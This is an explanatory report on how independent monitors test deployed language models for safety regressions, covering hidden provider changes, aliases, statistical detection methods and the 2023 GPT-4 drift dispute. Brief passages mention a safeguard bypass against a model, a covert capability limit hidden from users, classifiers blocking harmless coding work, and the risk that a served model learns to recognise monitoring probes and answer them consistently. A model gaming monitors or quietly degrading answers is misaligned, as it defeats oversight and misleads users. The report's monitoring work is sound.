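# When an outside monitor should publish evidence that a deployed AI model got worse

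## What outside monitors can see of a deployed model

Companies that serve large language models to the public (providers) keep changing them after release. They retrain the models, rewrite the instructions and filters around them, and swap one version for another while people are using the product. Providers do not always announce these updates. An outside monitor is a person or body that repeatedly tests a deployed model without working for the provider or taking its direction. Monitors look for changes, meaning systematic differences in a model's outputs between two dates, and above all for regressions, which are changes for the worse in a named behaviour, measured against a stated earlier baseline. For example, a chatbot would have regressed if it gave suicidal users a crisis-line number nine times out of ten in March and seven times out of ten in June.

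A monitor with a result suggesting that a deployed model got worse has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to publish, how much notice to give the provider first, and how to word the finding. These decisions are hard because an outsider sees only the text that goes into the system and the text that comes out.

### The parts behind a model name

The language model is only one part of the software that answers each message. Its weights are the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine what text it produces. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider places before whatever the user types. Safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, screen requests and answers and block what looks dangerous. A router picks which of several models will reply. The chat app adds memory of earlier conversations, web search and default settings. Programmers who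 use the developer interface (API) bypass most of the app. Each route to a model, such as the app or the API, is called a surface, and two surfaces can behave differently even when the model name is the same.

The provider can change any of these parts without changing the model's name. In October 2025 OpenAI retrained GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT, and kept the name. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the new version met the company's standard in 91% of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI announced this improvement, but a provider could also make a model worse in the same way without announcing it.

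A model's instructions and the code around them can affect its behaviour as much as its weights. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic posts in July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes a statement in which the team blamed an update to "an upstream code path". *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, by the governance researcher Chan, attributes the episode to an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The two accounts may be compatible, since code can feed text into a prompt, but outsiders still describe the cause of this very public failure in different terms.

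Classifiers change too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 returned from suspension on 1 July 2026 with the same name but a new classifier. In over 99% of cases, the classifier blocks one known technique for bypassing the safeguards. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, and the system sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

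Routers, which choose the model that answers each message, are perhaps the hardest part for a monitor to account for. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models from one message to the next when a conversation turned emotional. OpenAI later removed its router for free users and $5 subscribers, which The Decoder reported also ended the forwarding of messages that showed signs of distress. OpenAI justified the change by saying that the model now answering everyone scored as well or better on most safety tests. Anyone who tracked ChatGPT's answers about self-harm over those months was therefore measuring the router as much as any model.

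In November 2026, the Chinese provider DeepSeek offered programmers a safety check as an optional API setting, according to its *Change Log*. DeepSeek's own app already runs safety functions together with the model. A test through the API with the setting off therefore measures a different system from the one app users get.

### Aliases and snapshots

An alias is a model name whose underlying model can change. A snapshot is an identifier for one fixed version. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" stayed available to programmers without interruption while the company moved it through ten releases in nineteen months:

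| Date | Model behind "deepseek-chat" |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |

By April 2026 the name pointed to yet another model, V4-Flash, and DeepSeek planned to retire the name in July. DeepSeek has continued the practice with newer names. Programmers who request "deepseek-flash" have been getting a different model since 17 October 2026, with no change to how they call it. A company can also update its API and its app separately. On 31 July 2026 DeepSeek updated V4-Flash in the API but did not change the models in its app.

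DeepSeek published all these dates, so the switches were not silent updates (changes that affect a system's behaviour and that the provider does not publicly disclose). But the ten log entries do not show how the switches affected safety. Any scores they give are for mathematics, coding, instruction-following and similar skills, and none of the entries gives a figure for refusals or for the handling of users in distress.

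A snapshot is more reliable to test than an alias, but it is hard to tell from a name which one it is. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias and "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot. In it, Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind a snapshot. It doesn't promise this for the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next piece of text), and it tells customers that if they notice odd differences under a stable identifier, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

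*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether a model snapshot behaved the same a year later. The study asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 how much to invest in a fictional startup, varying only the founder's name, pronouns and university. It sent 5,400 queries in September 2025 and the same 5,400, identically worded, in September 2026. Taken together, the nine measured biases had shifted (p = 0.005). For instance, the bonus for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. No single shift survived the strictest correction for multiple tests, and the first round did not log which model the server reported. The study is decent evidence that something changed under a fixed model name, but it measured bias, not safety, and gives no evidence of which part changed.

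### Behaviours that matter for safety

Most changes in a model's output are harmless. A behaviour is safety-relevant if a worse version of it could plausibly injure someone. The clearest case is how a model responds to self-harm. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Another is whether a model refuses dangerous requests, such as a request to build a working attack on someone's software. Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, is also safety-relevant because a model may agree with a user who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. A model that reveals private data to the wrong person does harm even if the data is accurate, and this is a growing concern because chat apps now store personal details. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026)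 lists names, jobs, locations and past chats among the details that memory features can store.

Some providers publish a model spec, a document that describes how they intend their models to behave, which monitors can use as a standard for some of their tests. But as Chan notes, a user may not recognise manipulation while it is happening, and outsiders often cannot tell whether one bad answer is isolated or part of a wider problem. Monitors need to test repeatedly to tell the difference.

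### What providers disclose

A monitor would need to do much less testing if providers said clearly what they had changed. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, measured how far they do. Their Silent Updates Scorecard puts twenty-nine questions to the public documents and APIs of nine providers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. A shorter set covers seven hosts, companies that run other firms' models. The providers averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37, from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The individual answers are more useful than the totals:

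| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can fix in place | 5 of 9 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot that its safety evaluation tested | 1 of 9 |
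| Lets an outsider tie a served model to its published safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

GPT-5 illustrates the last row. OpenAI's safety report on it gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not specify which dated snapshot produced the results. Anthropic comes closest to linking its results to the deployed model, since it names the snapshot it tested, but customers must still trust the company that the same system is answering them. Chat apps are more opaque, since none of the seven providers with both an app and an API discloses which snapshot its app is running. Providers could technically avoid this opacity. One host, Replicate, already labels each deployment with a fingerprint computed from its contents, which lets a tester confirm later that nothing has changed.

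One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the cited evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed. What counts as flagging a safety-relevant change is a judgement call, so the "2 of 9" could easily be off by one. The zero is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples and a single one would have overturned it. Meta's total is low partly because its API was behind a waiting list for some of the study. The scores measure only disclosure, so a low score is not evidence of misconduct.

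Nobody outside the company can establish that a model has fallen below its published safety scores, because they cannot show that those scores were measured on the system now deployed. A monitor therefore has to measure its own baseline to compare later results against.

### Who monitors, and why

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessment relies on public information and products. Assessors do this work for different purposes.

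Academics need publishable results, so they have reason to use careful methods and can accept delay. Facchini's comparison took more than a year from first query to paper. Campaign groups choose tests that suit their cause. The Future of Free Speech, which advocates free expression, ranked models by their support for it and put xAI's Grok 4 first. A child-safety group would worry about models refusing too little, so it could see a drop in refusals as a regression when The Future of Free Speech would welcome it. Journalists work faster and want a story. They may also have a stake in the subject, as the BBC did when it tested four AI assistants on its own news articles and found that 19% of the answers introduced factual errors.

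Specialist evaluators have the most skill and sometimes privileged access, but providers grant that access through private contracts. Brundage and colleagues point out that providers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results, and they want auditors to disclose their financial ties and cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies. Hobby trackers, often programmers who use a model all day, have no such ties and tend to notice trouble first. In early 2026, for example, developers complained that Anthropic had quietly made its programming tool, Claude Code, worse. But hobby trackers rarely ask the same question twice under the same conditions, and satisfied users seldom post.

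### The argument for continuous monitoring

Most of this testing still happens once or at long intervals. Metaxa and Engler, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argue that this is no longer enough, for four reasons. Models vary from day to day as well as from version to version. Their answers are ephemeral. Providers embed models in larger systems whose filters differ. Models are also increasingly personalised, so two users may get different answers to the same question.

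Ephemerality seems the most serious of these. A researcher who suspects in June that a model has got worse cannot go back to March and ask it the same questions, so there is no baseline unless somebody collected its answers then.

Metaxa and Engler's system, AI Watchman, sends models the same queries on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, it recorded a rise in how often GPT-5 refused prompts about abortion. A week later the rate was back to normal. A monitor who tested once a quarter would have had roughly a one-in-thirteen chance of catching the rise. The results are preliminary, and Metaxa and Engler accept that they cannot prove what caused it. They are also arguing for funding for the kind of work they do. Whatever the cause, infrequent testing can miss a change this brief. Brundage and colleagues make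 a similar point about formal audits, where an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

The main obstacle is the expense of running enough queries. Metaxa and Engler found that a tester should repeat each prompt fifteen to twenty-five times to get a reliable result. Testing 300 topics each week with twenty repeats takes 6,000 weekly queries per model, in one language and through one interface. Some providers' terms of service may also restrict such testing. Providers could also tune their models to a fixed set of questions. Abraham and Bucknall suggest reducing this risk by rotating the questions or keeping some of them private.

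### Four choices

Suppose a weekly run shows that a chatbot's answers on self-harm have gotten worse. The monitor now has a signal, which is evidence that suggests a regression and justifies further checking but does not yet establish it. A monitor can respond to a signal in four ways, and can combine them.

One option for a monitor that suspects a regression is to keep testing. More data lowers the risk of a false alarm, a report of a regression that did not happen or that came from the test rather than the model. But if the model did get worse, users keep getting worse answers in the meantime, and the monitor may lose the chance to test it. A year after Facchini's first round, two of the four models tested had been retired and a third was no longer available through the original route. OpenAI plans to shut down the fourth in January 2027.

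The monitor can instead tell the provider, which alone can look inside the system and repair it. The provider can also quickly check whether it changed a classifier or a router that week, which an outsider might never work out. But the provider may then fix the fault or do nothing, without telling the public in either case.

A regulator who receives a monitor's evidence can demand answers, and sometimes do much more. In June 2026 the US government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers had found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users from 12 June to 1 July. Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter, says much weaker models could find the same software flaws that the report describes Fable 5 finding. The report was about a bypass rather than a regression, but a monitor that reports a regression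 should also expect little control over what the authority does with it.

The last choice is to tell the public, which can work fast. Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that deliberately weakened its answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page safety document. Researchers and developers protested within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that by the next day the company had apologised and decided to make the safeguard visible. Those critics could quote the provider's own words, but a monitor with only a run of falling test scores has weaker evidence. If the scores are misleading, publishing them may drive people in distress away from a service that was still helping them.

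## Testing whether the behaviour changed

A language model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so its safety scores go up and down even when nobody has touched it. A monitor that wants to tell a real change from this noise has to make most of its decisions before it sees any results. The procedure runs like this:

1. Choose the prompts, the rule for scoring the answers and the threshold at which a fall will count as a signal. Write all three down, with a date.
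2. Run the prompts and keep the full answers as a baseline, along with the date, the surface, the settings and any model identifier that the server returned.
3. Ask each prompt several times, because one answer is a poor guide to what the model usually does.
4. On a later date, run the same prompts with the same settings and compare the scores.
5. Repeat on a schedule, with a threshold strict enough for the number of tests.

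A monitor that skips the first step will often find an apparent change even when the model is the same. Suppose it tests twenty behaviours in an unchanged model, and counts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time as a change. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one behaviour will appear to have changed. If the monitor reports only that behaviour, readers can't know that it also tested nineteen others.

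The scoring rule has to cover answers that are neither a refusal nor full help. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), the paper that introduced AI Watchman, warns about the rise of "safe completions", in which a model withholds information without openly refusing. A rule that checks only for phrases like "I can't help with that" will miss these.

Most monitors will also need a second language model to do the scoring, since people can't read thousands of answers a week. These graders don't always agree. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), two graders labelled the same answers from two models and agreed 89% of the time. A grader can also change between March and June, just like the model under test, and the result will look like a regression. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) suggests keeping a fixed set of answers that people have already scored,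 and having the grader rescore some of them throughout the monitoring. If the scores for those answers move, the grader must have changed. When Li replaced the grader (Gemini 3.1 Pro) with Gemini 3.5 Flash, this check detected the swap in all 60 runs.

Larsen also measured how much the answers vary. Four small open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) answered 876 harmful requests twenty times each, with different random seeds and at different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each next piece of text. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got a refusal on some tries and partial or full help on others. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most likely text, 5% to 12% of the requests got inconsistent labels. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the verdict from all twenty only 92.5% of the time.

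The models responded most consistently to the fifteen requests about self-harm. That is encouraging for anyone who monitors this behaviour, but these were requests for harmful material, not messages from people in distress. Large commercial models may also vary more or less than these small ones.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering a model's temperature to get steadier answers. The change alters the model's behaviour and can make the scores noisier. In one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the smallest variance a tester can achieve.

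### Log-probability tracking

Running hundreds of safety prompts every hour would cost too much for most outsiders. A cheap test that can run all the time would help by showing when the expensive ones are worth running. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) developed such a test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the text along with the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually for five to twenty tokens. A probability of 50% has a logarithm of about −0.69, and a probability of 10% has one of about −2.30. These log probabilities carry much more information than the text, because a probability can fall from 50% to 48% without visibly changing the answer.

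Log probabilities also fluctuate a little between identical requests, since servers process requests in batches and on different machines. The method therefore compares averages:

1. Send the prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities. Do this several times on each of two dates.
2. For each token, average its log probability on each date. If a token is missing from one of the returned lists, use the lowest value in that list, since the true value can't be higher.
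3. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignore the sign, and average these differences over all the tokens. This gives the distance, S. If three tokens averaged −0.7, −1.6 and −2.5 on the first date and −0.9, −1.5 and −2.8 on the second, the differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and S is 0.2.
4. Run a permutation test to see whether S is larger than chance would make it. Pool the responses from both dates, shuffle them into two random groups, and compute S again. Repeat this many times. If only 3 shuffles in 1,000 give an S as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.003, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

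To see how small a change the method could detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, some with just one step of extra training. They compared the method with model equality testing, which compares longer answers to 25 prompts, and with tracking the model's accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice benchmark. The accuracy figure below is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly tests of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

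| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions, because their margins of error overlap, but it is more than a thousand times cheaper.

Chauvin and colleagues then sent an "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each of which is one model on one company's servers. They had no record of when real changes happened, so they used a cautious rule for flagging them. They compared each run of 24 hourly responses with the previous 24, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

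This rule flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and none of the providers the researchers asked confirmed one. All but three were in open-weight models, where users might expect the most stability. None were at the 19 OpenAI endpoints, where the study's average rate would have produced about six. OpenAI's API therefore seems to have been unusually stable. The published tracking ended in December 2025, so this doesn't conflict with Facchini's finding that a GPT-4.1 snapshot had shifted by September 2026. The method did flag a change in OpenAI's GPT-4o on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

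New weights, different chips and new server software can all change the log probabilities, and the method doesn't distinguish between them, so none of this shows that any model got worse. At one endpoint the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in the software that splits text into tokens.

The method can also miss a serious regression. A classifier that reacts only to dangerous requests, or a router that sends distressed users to a different model, will probably do nothing when the whole message is the letter x. A flagged change is a reason to run the safety prompts at once, but they are still worth running in months when no change is flagged.

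Testing also has practical limits. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. A provider could also learn to recognise the probes and give them consistent answers.

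### Tests that need only the text

A monitor can compare a model's answers even when an API returns only text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that takes answers to the same prompts from two sources, or from one source on two dates, and counts the positions at which pairs of answers have the same token. If nothing has changed, answers from different dates should resemble each other as much as answers from the same date do. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to save money. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and testing cost less than $1 per endpoint.

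The test seems less dependable than that figure suggests. When *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied it to quantised versions of smaller models, the test detected them less than 20% of the time, and often close to 5% of the time, which is no better than chance.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a method that uses fewer tokens. They look for short prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied, so that the model at temperature zero sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. To find these prompts, they try up to a few thousand candidates three times each and keep the ones that give different outputs. They sample each chosen prompt fifty times for the baseline, then three times at every check.

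Three samples are very few. Even if the model hasn't changed, a prompt that makes two tokens equally likely gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time. The method therefore averages over five prompts, and in the field test a shift had to last at least four days to count. Over 23 days the researchers found eight changes across 53 endpoints. In one case, the host Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one, which it had announced in its changelog. Hourly checks of these low-priced endpoints would cost about $0.52 a year each. The method needs suitable prompts, which the researchers found for only 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

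*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test that sends 800 short requests per round. In trials, it detected a new model version, new server software and quantisation in the first round after the change, but needed 18 rounds to detect a temperature cut from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but it gave no evidence that the model had become less safe. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every round in November 2025 set off an alarm, so an alarm there carried almost no information.

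If a model's weights are public, a tester can compare the API with a copy running on its own machines. *DiFR* (2025) describes one such test, which typically draws a hundred answers from the local copy for each answer from the API. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do this for ChatGPT or Claude, because the weights are not public.

### How many prompts

To find out whether a named behaviour got worse, a monitor has to score that behaviour directly, and this takes more prompts than most people would guess. Suppose a chatbot correctly refuses 95% of dangerous requests in March, and the monitor wants to notice if that falls to 90%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false positive if nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it is real (the power). The usual formula for the number of prompts on each date is:

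n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% power. With 0.95 and 0.90, this comes to 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 prompts on each date. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes a calculation of this kind. The number rises steeply as the fall gets smaller:

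| Fall in correct refusals | Prompts needed on each date |
|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 140 |
| 95% to 90% | 430 |
| 95% to 92% | 1,060 |
| 95% to 94% | 8,200 |

A monitor with 100 prompts would detect a fall from 95% to 90% about a quarter of the time, so finding no significant change is very weak evidence that the model is stable.

The 430 prompts have to be different, each chosen independently from the range of things users might ask. Asking twenty prompts twenty times each would produce 400 answers, but they would provide far less information. If a model always refuses a request, the second answer adds almost nothing to the first. In Larsen's tests, more than 70% of the requests got the same label on all twenty tries.

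To account for correlation between answers to the same prompt, a monitor can use a formula from survey statistics that divides the total number of answers by 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where K is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With twenty answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so 400 answers are worth about 38 independent ones.

Rephrasings and translations of one prompt cause the same problem, because they tend to succeed or fail together. Miller recalculated the margins of error for two benchmarks with related questions. The correct margin was three times the naive one for a benchmark with several questions about each passage of text, and nearly twice the naive one for a benchmark with the same mathematics problems translated into many languages.

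Repeats are still useful up to a point, and Miller gives a formula that shows where the point is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / δ²

In this formula, δ is the smallest change the monitor wants to detect. The two σ² terms are the randomness in answers to a single prompt on each date, and they shrink as K, the number of repeats, grows. The ω² term is how much the real change differs from prompt to prompt, and repeats don't reduce it. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable change from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5. By the same formula, a million repeats would only reduce it to 6.6.

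Using the same prompts on both dates also helps and takes fewer resources. Hard prompts tend to be hard both times, so comparing each prompt's results across the two dates removes much of the variation between prompts. The figure of 430 does not include this benefit, so it is somewhat cautious for a monitor that reuses its prompts.

Whether the monitor can treat repeats of the same request as independent depends on what it wants to claim. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A monitor that claims only that the model now refuses fewer of these twenty requests can treat the repeats as independent, because each is a new sample from the model. But usually the monitor wants to claim that the model handles self-harm worse, which covers thousands of questions it never asked.

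### False alarms add up

Suppose a monitor tests 20 behaviours in each of 10 models every week, at the 5% significance level. If nothing has changed, about 10 of the 200 weekly tests will still cross the threshold, or about 520 a year. All of these false alarms will look like regressions if the tests check only for declines, and about half will if they check for changes in both directions. To average one false alarm a year across 10,400 tests, the monitor needs a threshold of 1 in 10,400, or roughly 0.0001.

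With a threshold that strict, detecting the same fall from 95% to 90% takes about 1,230 prompts per test instead of 430. Running all 200 tests then requires nearly a quarter of a million answers a week.

Testing in two stages requires fewer answers. The monitor keeps the 5% threshold for the weekly run and retests the ten or so results that cross it at a threshold of about 0.002. That again allows about one false alarm a year, and the weekly total drops to around 95,000 answers. The retest should use prompts held back from the weekly run, with their own baseline. Otherwise, if the original baseline was too high by chance, the retest will repeat the error. However, both tests must detect a real fall, and each has an 80% chance of doing so, so the monitor catches only 64% of such falls in the first week. If the regression lasts, the monitor can catch it the week after.

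Statisticians also have standard corrections for a batch of tests. Holm's method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With 200 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/200, or 0.00025, the next below 0.05/199, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. *evalci* applies these corrections to every comparison in a study, including any the user might prefer to leave out.

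These corrections cover one batch at a time. A monitor that applied Holm's method separately each week could still raise a false alarm in two or three weeks of the year. The probability that a flagged regression is real also depends on how often models get worse, so it can't be worked out from the threshold alone.

### Tests that never stop

Some monitors add each new answer to the running data and test again, instead of waiting for a weekly batch. An ordinary significance test used this way raises too many false alarms. Li ran a 5% test after every new observation on data in which nothing ever changed, and 75% of the runs raised a false alarm. Someone who keeps testing until a result is significant will usually get one eventually. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that an ordinary p-value is valid only if the tester fixed the sample size in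 advance.

Sequential methods avoid this problem. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the task as detecting a change in the distribution of scores that arrive one after another. The change happens at an unknown moment, and the monitor wants an alarm soon after it and rarely before it.

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, can detect a small decline by adding up shortfalls over several weeks. Suppose the baseline is 95% and the monitor ignores shortfalls of up to 2.5 points. Each week it subtracts the score from 92.5 and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero if the total goes negative. Scores of 95, 91, 92, 91 and 91 give totals of 0, 1.5, 2, 3.5 and 5. If the alarm threshold is 4.5, the total crosses it in the fifth week. With 100 prompts a week, none of these scores would be a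 statistically significant fall by itself.

The monitor has to work out where to set the alarm threshold, for instance by simulating how often an unchanged model would cross it. Every CUSUM chart eventually gives a false alarm, and a higher threshold only delays it. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that CUSUM might improve on their own alarm rule. Li tested a closely related method, which kept false alarms within the limit but detected a small real change in a grader only 8% of the time. Li was proposing a rival method, and one experiment doesn't settle which is better.

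Li's own method uses e-values, which work like bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each answer, at odds that would be fair if the model still refused correctly 95% of the time. For example, it can double its money after every failure and multiply it by 0.947 after every correct refusal. If the rate is still 95%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1, so the monitor can expect no gain. If the rate has dropped to 90%, the money tends to grow.

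A theorem published by the mathematician Jean Ville in 1939 implies that someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The monitor can therefore check its winnings after every answer and raise the alarm at $20, and the risk of a false alarm will never exceed 5%, however long it continues. After a drop to 90%, the monitor would need roughly 145 answers to turn $1 into $20. If it runs 200 tests at once, waiting until a test reaches $4,000 before raising the alarm keeps the chance of ever having a false alarm in any of them to 5%. Turning $1 into $4,000 would take about 400 answers.

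These numbers are slightly optimistic because they assume that the monitor knows the 95% exactly, when in practice it has an estimate from a limited baseline. Li allows a margin of five percentage points for this when monitoring a product's quality, and the same margin here would completely hide the drop from 95% to 90%. The simple bet also loses about half its money every 40 answers while the model is unchanged, so after a year without a change there is almost nothing left. Better versions bet very little until the evidence starts to build, or start again with a new $1 at intervals. Restarting brings back a low but steady rate of false alarms.

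Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, used this kind of betting to test for changes in one behaviour, toxicity. Their test sends the same prompts to the old and new versions of a model, scores each answer for toxicity, and uses a small neural network trained on the earlier scores to choose the next bet. The tester can also set a tolerance so that small differences don't trigger an alarm. The researchers removed the safety training from three open-weight models, making ten damaged versions of each. With up to 2,000 answers per run, the test detected even the least damaged versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, while false alarms stayed below 5%. It needed fewer answers when the damage was greater.

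An outsider using this test on a commercial model will need saved answers from the old version if the provider has already replaced it. The test also detects changes in either direction, so it would flag a model that became less toxic too.

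## Checking that the change is a real loss of safety

A statistically significant fall in a safety score is good evidence that something changed. It is weaker evidence that the product became more dangerous for the people who use it. Suppose a chatbot gave a crisis-line number in 90% of test conversations in March and 80% in June, with enough prompts to rule out chance. Seven other explanations could account for the fall, or change what a monitor can fairly say about it:

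| Explanation | How it could produce the fall |
|---|---|
| Wrong surface | The monitor tested the API, and the chat app still gives the number as often as before |
| Changed default settings | The API now uses less reasoning unless the caller asks for more |
| Drifting grader | The model that scores the answers has become stricter |
| Unrepresentative prompts | The chatbot got worse only on an odd phrasing that fills half the test set |
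| Deliberate policy change | The provider now wants the chatbot to ask about the danger before it gives a number |
| Trade against over-refusal | The provider stopped the chatbot from giving the number to people discussing sad novels, and it now misses some real cases too |
| Fix already shipped | The provider repaired the fault last week |

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

An unrepresentative set of prompts caused the best-known mistake in this field. In July 2023, many ChatGPT users suspected that it was getting dumber, and a new paper seemed to prove them right. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and GPT-4 did far worse in June. GPT-4's code also ran without edits for only 10% of problems in June, down from 52% in March.

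Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version was really checking, and the June version looked terrible only because "composite" was never the right answer in the original test. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people had confused capability (what a model can do) with behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Providers often adjust behaviour with cheap extra training, while capabilities come mostly from the long and expensive first stage of training, which providers don't repeat.

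A later version of the paper includes 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still falls, from 84% to 51%. This appears to conflict with the critics' findings because the two teams used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and most random composites have a small factor that makes them easy to identify. The March version could identify 16450 as even, for instance. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. The March version seemed competent on easy composites but was guessing on hard ones, so the choice of numbers largely determined how big the decline seemed.

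GPT-4 produced less working code in June because it had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, which display it neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version 52%. GPT-4 had also mostly become safer. Between March and June, the share of 100 sensitive questions it answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, and the success rate of a popular trick for getting around its refusals fell from 78% to 31%. Zou, a coauthor, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

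The distinction between capability and behaviour matters less for safety than it did in that argument. A chatbot that no longer gives a crisis-line number has become less safe, even if it still could give one. But safety tests can repeat the mistakes in the test, so a monitor should include prompts for which the opposite answer is right. It should also read the failed answers before trusting the score, because a hundred failures may all come from one change in formatting.

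### The API and the chat app

Most monitors test through the API because it is cheap and easy to automate, but most people use the app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the two. Between March and May 2026, they put the same questions, five times each, to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the app. On nine benchmarks of ability, bias and sycophancy, API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average.

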